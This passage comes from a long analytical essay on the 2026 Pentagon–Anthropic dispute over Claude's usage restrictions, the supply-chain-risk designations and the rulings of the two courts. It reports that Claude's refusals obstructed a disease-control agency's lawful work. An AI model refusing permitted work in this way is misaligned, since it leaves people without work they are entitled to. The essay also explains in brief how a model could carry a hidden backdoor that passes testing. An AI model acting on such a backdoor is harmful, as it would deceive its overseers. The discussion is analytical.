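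Continued use of Claude fits better with a fear about future versions, since an installed model does not change until someone replaces it. The government moved to that argument during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said the government had changed its reason after learning that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and he called the change evidence of pretext. It could also be an honest correction. But one might expect officials who drop their main reason for a decision to reconsider it, and Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth refused to do so on 3 June.

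In his email of 4 March, which said that the two sides were "very close here", Michael thanked Amodei for replying quickly, attached new contract language and said he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". The government's lawyers later used the continued talks to argue that the dispute was not about Anthropic's speech, since the Pentagon would otherwise have stopped negotiating after the company's public statements. Lin thought that officials had punished the company publicly while negotiating with it privately, and might well have made a quiet deal afterwards.

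The lawyers also told her that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. If Michael believed this on 4 March, he had little reason to hurry, because a signed contract would not have removed the danger. A signature would have removed the danger only if the danger was the refusal itself. The government could best reply, in line with Harlow's argument, that a company willing to sign would have shown itself to be a partner.

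The problem arose again with Mythos, the model that Anthropic offered for defensive cybersecurity in April. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Michael tried to separate Mythos from the question of Anthropic's status as a vendor. MeriTalk quotes him calling Mythos a "national security moment" and adding that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War". Although a government can reasonably want a dangerous supplier's best tool for finding holes in its own networks, the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon and handles some of the country's most sensitive systems. When Lin asked in July whether any agency had expanded its use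 of Claude, Harlow objected that the information was confidential and postdated the decision under review, and said he was not authorised to give a substantive response.

The record fits officials who had come to distrust and resent Anthropic much better than officials who expected sabotage. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit said at the May argument that she saw no evidence of malice "despite the best efforts" of Michael. Mongan argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted instead of taking a public stand on two clauses. Some evidence does suggest that officials feared sabotage. The Pentagon audited the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, as worried officials would, although the government did not claim that the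 audit had found any. It also kept removing Claude and planned to finish by 30 September.

### Was it simply retaliation?

A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of security, is that the government retaliated because Anthropic defied it and criticised it in public. Lin reached roughly this conclusion about the posts and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had made the other designation because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

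Lin gave weight to the timing, since the posts appeared the day after Amodei published his refusal. But Hegseth had set the deadline three days before, so he might well have acted on 27 February even if Amodei had refused in private. The officials' written statements are stronger evidence. Michael cited the company's choice to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon as a reason to distrust it. The government also relied in court on a leaked note in which Amodei told his staff that officials disfavoured Anthropic for supporting regulation and not supporting Trump. But the press published that note on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, so it cannot have been one of his reasons.

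The breadth of the measures also suggests they were meant to punish Anthropic. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, including the one that oversees housing finance, and Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to defence. Extending the measures that far would do little to protect a weapons system from a poisoned model.

Retaliation is a good explanation of why officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, or at least of why they went so far, but it explains less well why they chose this method. They could have just cancelled the contract and insulted the company. Calling it a security risk gave them a legal power to exclude it without the usual advance notice, a reason for judges to defer to them, and a way to warn other defence contractors that none could ignore. The two accounts are therefore compatible, with retaliation as a motive and securitization as the means. But if everyone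 who complied was just following orders or avoiding a penalty, coercion would explain the outcome and securitization theory would add little.

### Who accepted the claim outside the courts

Most federal agencies obeyed within hours or days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Agencies usually cited the president's instruction as their reason. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, came closest to repeating the claim of danger, but its statement was about rejecting "attempts to politicize" national security work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) likewise describes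 the agencies as responding to the president's directive and the designation.

The agencies' later actions are better evidence of whether they believed Claude was a threat than what officials said. On 26 March Lin suspended the posts and the Section 3252 designation but left the government free to drop Anthropic by lawful means. In July, Mongan told her that most agencies were still working with the company. Two had paused their contracts, and he knew of none that had cancelled since her order. Harlow said that several agencies were running pilot programmes already due to expire in August. Agencies that really feared Claude would probably have looked sooner for another way to stop using it.

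The claim became more firmly established inside the Pentagon. In a memorandum that CBS News obtained, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior leaders that Anthropic's products presented "an unacceptable supply chain risk" on all the department's systems. She gave them 180 days to remove the software and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. Whatever Davies and her staff privately thought, they were now treating Anthropic as a security matter in their routine work. The Paris School looks for this kind of evidence.

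Contractors were mostly frightened and confused. They complied because they feared the government, though their trade associations rejected its reasoning. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to warfare. Law firms advised clients to re-examine their ties to the company. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" and feared that the government could take the same measures against them. TechNet (2026), a technology lobby group, and three other associations also backed Anthropic in the appeals court. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reported that one of the three, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was still objecting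 in September.

Members of Congress did little to stop the designation, though some disliked the dispute. The unsigned *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a weak source, says that two Republican and two Democratic senators, including the leaders of the Armed Services Committee, urged the Pentagon to resolve the dispute before the deadline, and that Senator Thom Tillis called the situation "sophomoric". On 5 March, leaders from national security, business and technology wrote to the heads of both armed services committees to object, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had to notify Congress but did not need its consent, and the committees did not ask for more information after his notices. Members may have accepted the claim that Anthropic was a threat, or they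 may equally have wanted to avoid a fight with the president.

People with long experience of security largely rejected the claim that Anthropic's refusal was a threat. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court. Former national security officials also filed one, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, filed another with a policy institute. In the district court, 38 employees of major AI firms told Judge Lin that the measures would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. But OpenAI, one of their employers, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

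The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen briefs from outside groups and individuals supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. These numbers are a poor measure of opinion, because Anthropic's supporters had more reason to organise and the government could speak for itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote the brief supporting the government and also criticised Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He worried about the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". He described a danger without accusing Anthropic of treachery, so people who thought Michael's memorandum absurd could still accept his argument.

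Hegseth did not legally need public support to act. His own subordinates, whose acceptance mattered most, treated the claim that Anthropic's refusal was a threat as settled. Nearly everyone else either obeyed without endorsing the claim or openly said it was wrong. On this evidence, the securitizing move partly succeeded, and its success outside the Pentagon owed more to coercion than to persuasion.

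### Did safety advocates prepare the ground?

Some critics think AI companies brought this on themselves. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that Anthropic and other leading developers invited government control by spending years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for limits on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim to control the technology than a company does. The developers had assumed they would be the responsible stewards. The government agreed that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked but rejected the idea that private firms should oversee it. The institute adds that the comparison was partly self-interested, because strict controls would also keep out competitors.

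Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raises a related objection. He argues that so many people have an incentive to build rival models that a few stewards could never keep control. He thinks that the best defence against AI is more AI, and that open development is therefore safer than restricted access.

The argument is strong as a point about consistency, because anyone who says that a product resembles a nuclear weapon should expect the state to take an interest in who controls it. But it has less support as an account of what happened in February. Neither Trump nor Hegseth wrote that AI was too dangerous for private hands. Hegseth had treated worries about AI safety as "utopian idealism" in his January strategy, and he mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism" in his post. Both men argued from the president's authority over the armed forces, and they could have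 made the same argument about any military supplier.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, provide some evidence about who used security language before the dispute. They studied 25 texts and statements from American government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", counted how often each appeared, and noted which appeared together. They then sorted the texts by two kinds of security language. In threat-based language, a speaker names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action. In risk-based language, a speaker describes possible harms that officials should manage over time through precautions and rules.

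Government bodies wrote about AI in very different terms. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the coded passages and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60 per cent and regulation 20.32 per cent. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a body's mandate helps explain its language. They noticed that threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few documents to be sure the administration made the difference.

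Most scientists and safety groups in the sample described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing scholars call macrosecuritization. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that presented the United States as the defender of a free world under threat from China.

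These findings give safety advocates a partial reply. The commission was describing AI as a matter of national rivalry in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, so the Pentagon did not need to learn this language from advocates. Advocates also had a different idea of what was under threat. Someone who fears for humanity can want every government to accept limits, whereas Hegseth wanted his own government to be free of them. A person can also ask a legislature to regulate AI without agreeing that a defence secretary should be able to punish a supplier.

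The study cannot settle the matter, however, because counting words does not show who influenced whom, the researchers chose the texts themselves, and AI developers were not one of their three groups. The researchers also warn that treating AI as a security issue makes radical policies easier to accept, and they would prefer that governments manage AI risks through ordinary regulation. Safety advocates had a very different emergency in mind, but they may have added to a general sense that AI was a matter for emergency powers.

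Officials drew more directly on safety research when they warned about what a model might contain. Michael's warnings about a "black box" with "hidden biases or backdoors" resemble safety researchers' statements about how hard models are to inspect. When the D.C. Circuit explained how Anthropic restricts Claude, it quoted Amodei's statement that training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality." Anthropic published such material so that outsiders could judge its methods, and the government used it as evidence that the company's values might end up inside a weapons system. A developer could drop the comparison with nuclear weapons fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to stop describing how it shapes its models, because outsiders would then have little basis for checking its safety claims.

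## The argument that a supplier's restrictions are a real danger

Officials may have resented Anthropic and still been right that its restrictions were dangerous. The best argument for that view doesn't need a saboteur. Thayer holds that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access to critical technology" can put operations at risk even if the supplier means no harm. Spelled out, the argument runs:

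1. The military comes to depend on the model.
2. The supplier can make the model fail to perform when needed, through contract terms, training or a later version.
3. The military cannot inspect the model well enough to rule this out.
4. Decisions about the lawful use of force belong to the elected government, not to a company.
5. Excluding the supplier is therefore a security measure.

Supporters of this argument emphasize different points. Sharon Swingle, who argued the government's case in the D.C. Circuit for the Justice Department, suggested that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. Thayer's colleagues at the America First Policy Institute care most about who decides. O'Neill (2026), announcing the institute's brief in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that private companies should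 not "dictate the terms of war". Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, drew the more modest lesson that the Pentagon may do without a supplier whose conditions might interfere with essential operations.

### How far the military depended on Claude

By early 2026, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic's Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the judges noted that the department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. The judges also declined to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic's own complaint described Claude as the only frontier model on the classified systems.

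But officials did not expect the dependence to last. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and he allowed six months for the change. Also, if the fear is that soldiers will be left without Claude, removing it guarantees that they will be. The government's supporters could answer that a planned loss is much easier to handle than a sudden one, because units have time to train on a replacement. That is a good answer if a sudden loss was a serious possibility.

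It is also unclear how often the two restrictions would have got in the way. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. Any conflict would then arise in borderline cases. Suppose a warship uses a model to pick out incoming drones, and a sailor has three seconds to approve each shot. Lawyers would disagree about whether three seconds is long enough for the sailor to be making the decision, and the captain could not wait for them to agree. So a restriction can cause hesitation even where nobody plans to break it. A military that relies on the product has reason to want such questions settled in advance, and clearer drafting would settle many of them.

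### What Anthropic can and cannot do to Claude

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence is against him, and the government did not dispute it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company has no access to a model after handing it over to the Pentagon or its contractor. Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read military users' prompts. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene.

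This makes a deployed Claude model more like a delivered machine than a service that its owner runs from day to day. Starlink is such a service, and its owner declined in 2022 to extend the satellite network's coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy answered that a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch a model the way software companies patch their programs, and has to train a new one that completely replaces it. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

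That leaves contract terms, training and new versions. Contract terms can only work through people, such as an officer who holds back or a contractor's lawyer who advises against a task. This is why Michael worried about the "approval role", his name for the real-time call that the Pentagon would have had to make to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policies themselves. Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did, so an officer who skipped the call would have breached a contract but could still have used the model. But armed forces generally try to keep their contracts, and a rule that people would have to ignore in an emergency is a bad one. The Pentagon had good reason to reject the procedure, and it could do so by not signing.

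The closest thing to a real test was the query to Palantir, apparently about the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Bot Mutiny quotes Michael's conclusion that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner".

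Michael and the D.C. Circuit described this episode differently. If the existing contract clearly permitted the use, as Michael wrote, the restrictions did not apply, and an "any lawful use" clause would not have stopped an executive from asking a question. If the two sides disagreed about whether the restrictions covered the operation, as the D.C. Circuit described it, the episode supports the government's argument more, because a live operation had come close to what a restriction prohibited. But even then, the uncertainty was about what Anthropic might do or say, and the company could not have interfered with the deployed model.

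Training is how a supplier's values can stop a model from working. The government's briefs repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin did not describe the prompts, but a model trained never to help with biological weapons might refuse questions from a disease agency. During the negotiations, Amodei told Michael that the problem was "now almost resolved". Nothing presented to Lin suggested that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the repair.

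Anthropic did not mean to obstruct a public health agency, but its model did so anyway. The government can cite this as an example of what Thayer means by a risk without sabotage. The example is less clearly relevant to the military. Anthropic makes Claude Gov partly so that government users do not run into the commercial model's limits, and according to Lin it has only some of the commercial protections. A soldier also knows at once when the model refuses, and can switch to an alternative if there is one and there is time.

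An explanation by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, may be better evidence for the government. The D.C. Circuit quoted him as explaining that the company's constitution trains Claude to respect "values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model with such values might do a lawful surveillance task poorly, perhaps without refusing outright, even if the contract permitted the task. This is a reasonable worry about the product, but the signature Hegseth demanded would not have addressed it, because changing the contract would not have retrained the model.

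Anthropic said in its defence that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority of the appeals court thought this defence failed for new versions, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each one and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court was right about how the technology is used. In his January strategy, Hegseth called for the newest models within 30 days of their release, and an army that kept its early 2026 model would soon have a much worse one than its rivals. A supplier that trains every replacement therefore has lasting influence over what the army can do.

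But the new argument describes a different danger from Michael's, which was a model failing in battle. If a supplier trains future versions to do less, the Pentagon must choose between an ageing model that works and a new one it distrusts. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon controls when it installs any new version, so it can keep the old one while it tests the new one or looks for another supplier. Falling behind this way is a serious problem for a military, but it takes months, and officials can see it coming.

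### How much testing can rule out

Pentagon staff and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate the intended work and compare its answers with those from earlier models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Michael's memorandum did not mention the tests or explain why they would miss the biases and backdoors he feared.

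Tests catch some kinds of failure better than others. If a model often refuses to analyse a certain type of intelligence report, as happened at the disease agency, testers who use similar reports will probably notice. They are much less likely to catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Someone could train a model to plan supply routes well everywhere except in one country, and testers who never asked about that country would pass it. Testers cannot try every prompt, and nobody can yet determine a large model's goals from its internal numbers with any confidence. Hegseth's 30-day target also leaves them less time to test. So the premise that the military can't fully inspect a model is true if "rule this out" means being certain.

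Judge Katsas saw the model's unpredictability as the core of the case. In May he told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about the kill switch, because officials "still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable." But Axios noted that AI models are opaque whoever makes them, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Opacity alone is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models harder, or to keep all of them away from the most dangerous tasks. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not solve the problem, because that model would be opaque too.

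To single out Anthropic, the government must also argue that Anthropic is less trustworthy than its rivals. Swingle's "new red lines" argument is meant to show this. It has some merit, because a seller's attitude matters more when the buyer cannot inspect the product, and a seller who considers some lawful uses wrong has a motive to train its models against them. A cautious official might prefer a supplier with no such opinions. But Anthropic had been giving up restrictions during the talks, not adding them, and it told the Pentagon which two it would keep. That candour is some evidence of how it would behave later, whereas a supplier that accepts any terms has told the buyer less about what its models will do.

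The judges never had to decide how probable sabotage was. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Judges have sound reasons to defer to a defence secretary in wartime, but in deferring they decide only who gets to assess the danger, so their deference is poor evidence of how large it is.

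### A private veto, or a declined sale?

Thayer objects to a company taking "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", but not to a company declining the government's business. He wants the people most accountable to the public, not "profit-seeking corporations", to set the terms of war.

Amodei agreed with part of this, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two men differ over whether a condition of sale amounts to a military decision. A company that refuses to sell leaves the government as free as it was before. But a company that sells on conditions and then becomes hard to replace can end up shaping what an army does, and voters cannot remove its directors. Its influence depends on what alternatives the government has. While Claude was the only frontier model on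 the classified networks, Anthropic's terms were close to being the rule for everyone who worked there. Once the Pentagon installs a rival, those terms apply only to the use of Claude. If every leading developer insisted on the same clause, they would together have made public policy, even if their reasons were good.

"Veto" is a misleading word for what happened, since the Pentagon had bought Claude with both restrictions in place. It later wanted different terms, as any customer may, but a supplier that keeps to the original agreement has not taken any new power.

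A company has little freedom to decline a sale if the government punishes it for declining. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson warned in her D.C. Circuit dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anyone who agrees with Thayer that a company may decline a sale should share some of this worry, at least when the penalty goes beyond losing the contract.

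An "any lawful use" clause excludes illegal uses, but how much it protects against depends on who interprets the law. For secret work, that is usually the government's own lawyers, and a judge may hear of it only years later, if ever. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which had no basis in any statute, is a reason to doubt that the government will always read the law correctly.

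Anthropic's argument about surveillance goes further, because it applies even when the lawyers read the law correctly. The company told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", which is hard to dispute. For most of the last century, following one person took a team of officers, so the expense protected people even where the law did not. A model that can track everyone through purchased records removes that protection without any change in the law.

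It is less obvious that a supplier should fill the gap. A developer whose owners oppose defending a certain ally could forbid the use of its model in that ally's defence. Many people who welcomed Anthropic's surveillance restriction would then want Congress to have the last word. A contract term is also weak protection, because it covers only one company's product and the company can trade it away, as Anthropic did with most of its other restrictions during the talks. The private-veto objection to the surveillance restriction is stronger than Anthropic's defenders usually admit.

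The restriction on autonomous weapons is easier to defend, because it rests mainly on what the maker knows about its product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its "understanding of how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Similarly, a crane maker can refuse to certify a crane for fifty tonnes without taking control of the building site. The Pentagon could reply that it wants the warning without the prohibition, since a commander in a desperate position may be right to use a system beyond its safe limits. The elected government has the better claim to make that decision, because it answers for the soldiers who die either way, but this does not oblige the maker to supply the system.

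### Stop buying, exclude, or penalise

Supporters of the government's position tend not to distinguish between three possible measures. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. It could go further and exclude Claude from every military system, including those that contractors build. The government could also penalise Anthropic's business with customers that have no connection to the military.

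The Pentagon needs hardly any of the argument to justify ending its purchases. It may prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and the premise about elected government is more than enough to justify that choice. Lin called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the removal. Eastman's point that the Pentagon need not rely on such a supplier supports only a decision to stop buying. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose the rarely used supply chain law instead.

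Exclusion needs more justification than ending direct purchases, and the argument is strongest here. A contractor might build Claude into a logistics program that the Pentagon then buys, so the department could depend on the model without having signed Anthropic's terms. That exposure would remain if the department only stopped buying Claude directly. The premises about training, new versions and imperfect inspection all apply to such a program. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor.

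Lin was less impressed by the point about contractors. Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might have left a gap, but no official recorded having checked. The Pentagon could also have excluded Claude only from weapons and surveillance systems, where the restrictions applied, and kept it in programs that sort spare parts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed in support of the company, agreed that the power to exclude "deserves serious respect" but noted that Congress had defined the risk in technical and operational terms. The technical evidence made some exclusion defensible as a precaution, but the case for excluding Claude everywhere depends on distrust of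 Anthropic, the least documented part of the government's argument.

None of the premises supports penalties on a supplier's business unrelated to military systems. If an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to answer questions about its employees' holidays, no restriction, refusal or hidden flaw in the model can make a missile miss. But Hegseth's ban covered such uses. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The ban makes sense as a way to deter other suppliers from setting conditions. Some officials may think that aim worthwhile in wartime, but they would have to defend the ban as a way to compel suppliers, because the danger inside military systems cannot justify it.

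In practice, though, exclusion from military systems extends to other business even where no ban applies. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the exclusion, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere. A company whose programmers move between military and civilian projects may find it expensive to keep the two uses separate. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome responded to the court's September ruling by suggesting that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

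## What "supply chain risk" means in law, and why two courts disagreed

Hegseth claimed legal authority to exclude Anthropic under two laws at once, Section 3252 and FASCSA. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that he could not use Section 3252 against the company, but a month later the D.C. Circuit ruled that he could use FASCSA. Both courts considered the same refusal and the same weeks of negotiation. They disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because the judges interpreted those events differently.

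### Two laws, two definitions

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Senate report had warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" left the Pentagon open to attack, because suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into its networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". FASCSA followed in 2018, with a definition that looks much the same at first glance.

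| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| The feared result | Someone can "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | Someone can "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
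| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that agencies use |
| Warning to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under Section 3252, officials have to show that the supplier might act as an adversary. FASCSA has no such requirement and covers risks from "any person," so an American company with no foreign ties can be a supply chain risk. But officials must still fear that the company will do one of the things the statute lists, and Anthropic's case depended on the last one.

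"Subvert" nearly always implies an attempt to undermine something. "Manipulate" can be innocent, as when an engineer manipulates a valve, or sinister, as when a fraudster manipulates a company's accounts. If FASCSA uses the innocent meaning, a supplier can be a risk just by controlling how its product works, whereas the sinister meaning requires wrongful intent.

Both laws let officials keep a supplier out of certain contracts and subcontracts. Under Section 3252, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, the defence secretary can, for example, reject a bidder whose supply chain fails an evaluation or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. He cannot make other companies stop all business with the supplier.

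Before using either law, an official must find in writing that exclusion is "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. It does not require him to warn the supplier, and Lin supposed this was because Congress was thinking of foreign enemies, who mostly have no constitutional right to a hearing. Under FASCSA the supplier normally gets a hearing before it is excluded, but an agency head can postpone the hearing by finding that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

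### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor on Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's post on X and the Section 3252 designation.

Anthropic first claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government would then lose unless it could show that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that there had been no speech, only a negotiation over terms. Lin answered that a contract can raise questions of great public importance, and that Anthropic was arguing in public about how far the government should be able to use AI.

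Lin found the motive in the officials' words, including the complaints about Anthropic's public statements in Michael's memorandum. The government insisted that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused silently. But its lawyers had also said that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic could escape by signing. The conflict between the two statements does suggest that the lawyers were defending a different rationale from the one Hegseth had acted on.

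Governments have more freedom to respond to speech when they act as employers or customers than when they regulate the public. Lin held that the Pentagon had gone well beyond acting as a customer, because the measures covered every agency and other companies' private business. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the looser standard. When asked at the July hearing whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

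Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. Officials had publicly labelled the company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling nine days earlier on Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless the matter is especially urgent, officials must tell a company in such a position what unclassified evidence they have and let it answer before they act. Given that chance, Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to its models once the Pentagon installs them.

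Lin read the definition of supply chain risk in Section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On that reading, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. She thought that if distrust were enough to justify a designation, the requirement that it be necessary would no longer limit anything.

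Hegseth had also skipped steps. He declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered one. He discussed none in his six identical notices to congressional committees. Michael's office produced the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's rules assigned it to another office. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Hegseth or Congress would have done with better information.

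Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was the easiest issue. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban, and argued that he could not have meant it literally because he had no power to impose it. Lin replied that a defence secretary could enforce such a ban quietly by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that one claim did not cover the interim steps that were all five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken. She still held that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's directive set aside. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day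 delay because it had operated under her preliminary order for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Under FASCSA, suppliers' challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so that court had its own case about the second designation. Anthropic first asked it to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. In their *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases in wartime. Such a decision is mostly about who should bear the risk of waiting. Henderson still sided with Anthropic in September, so the April order was a poor guide to who was right about the law.

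On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, describes in detail how they read the definition. Anthropic had argued that Congress was guarding against "hostile nation states and other bad actors", so the definition must require ill intent. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those meanings a supplier can meet the definition without a bad motive, so what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

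There is a decent case for this reading. Congress replaced both "adversary" and "subvert" from the 2010 wording. It attached "maliciously" to one item on the list but not to "extract data" or "manipulate". Motive is also hard to prove before the damage is done. And a soldier whose software fails is in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant harm, as Thayer argued in his brief for the government.

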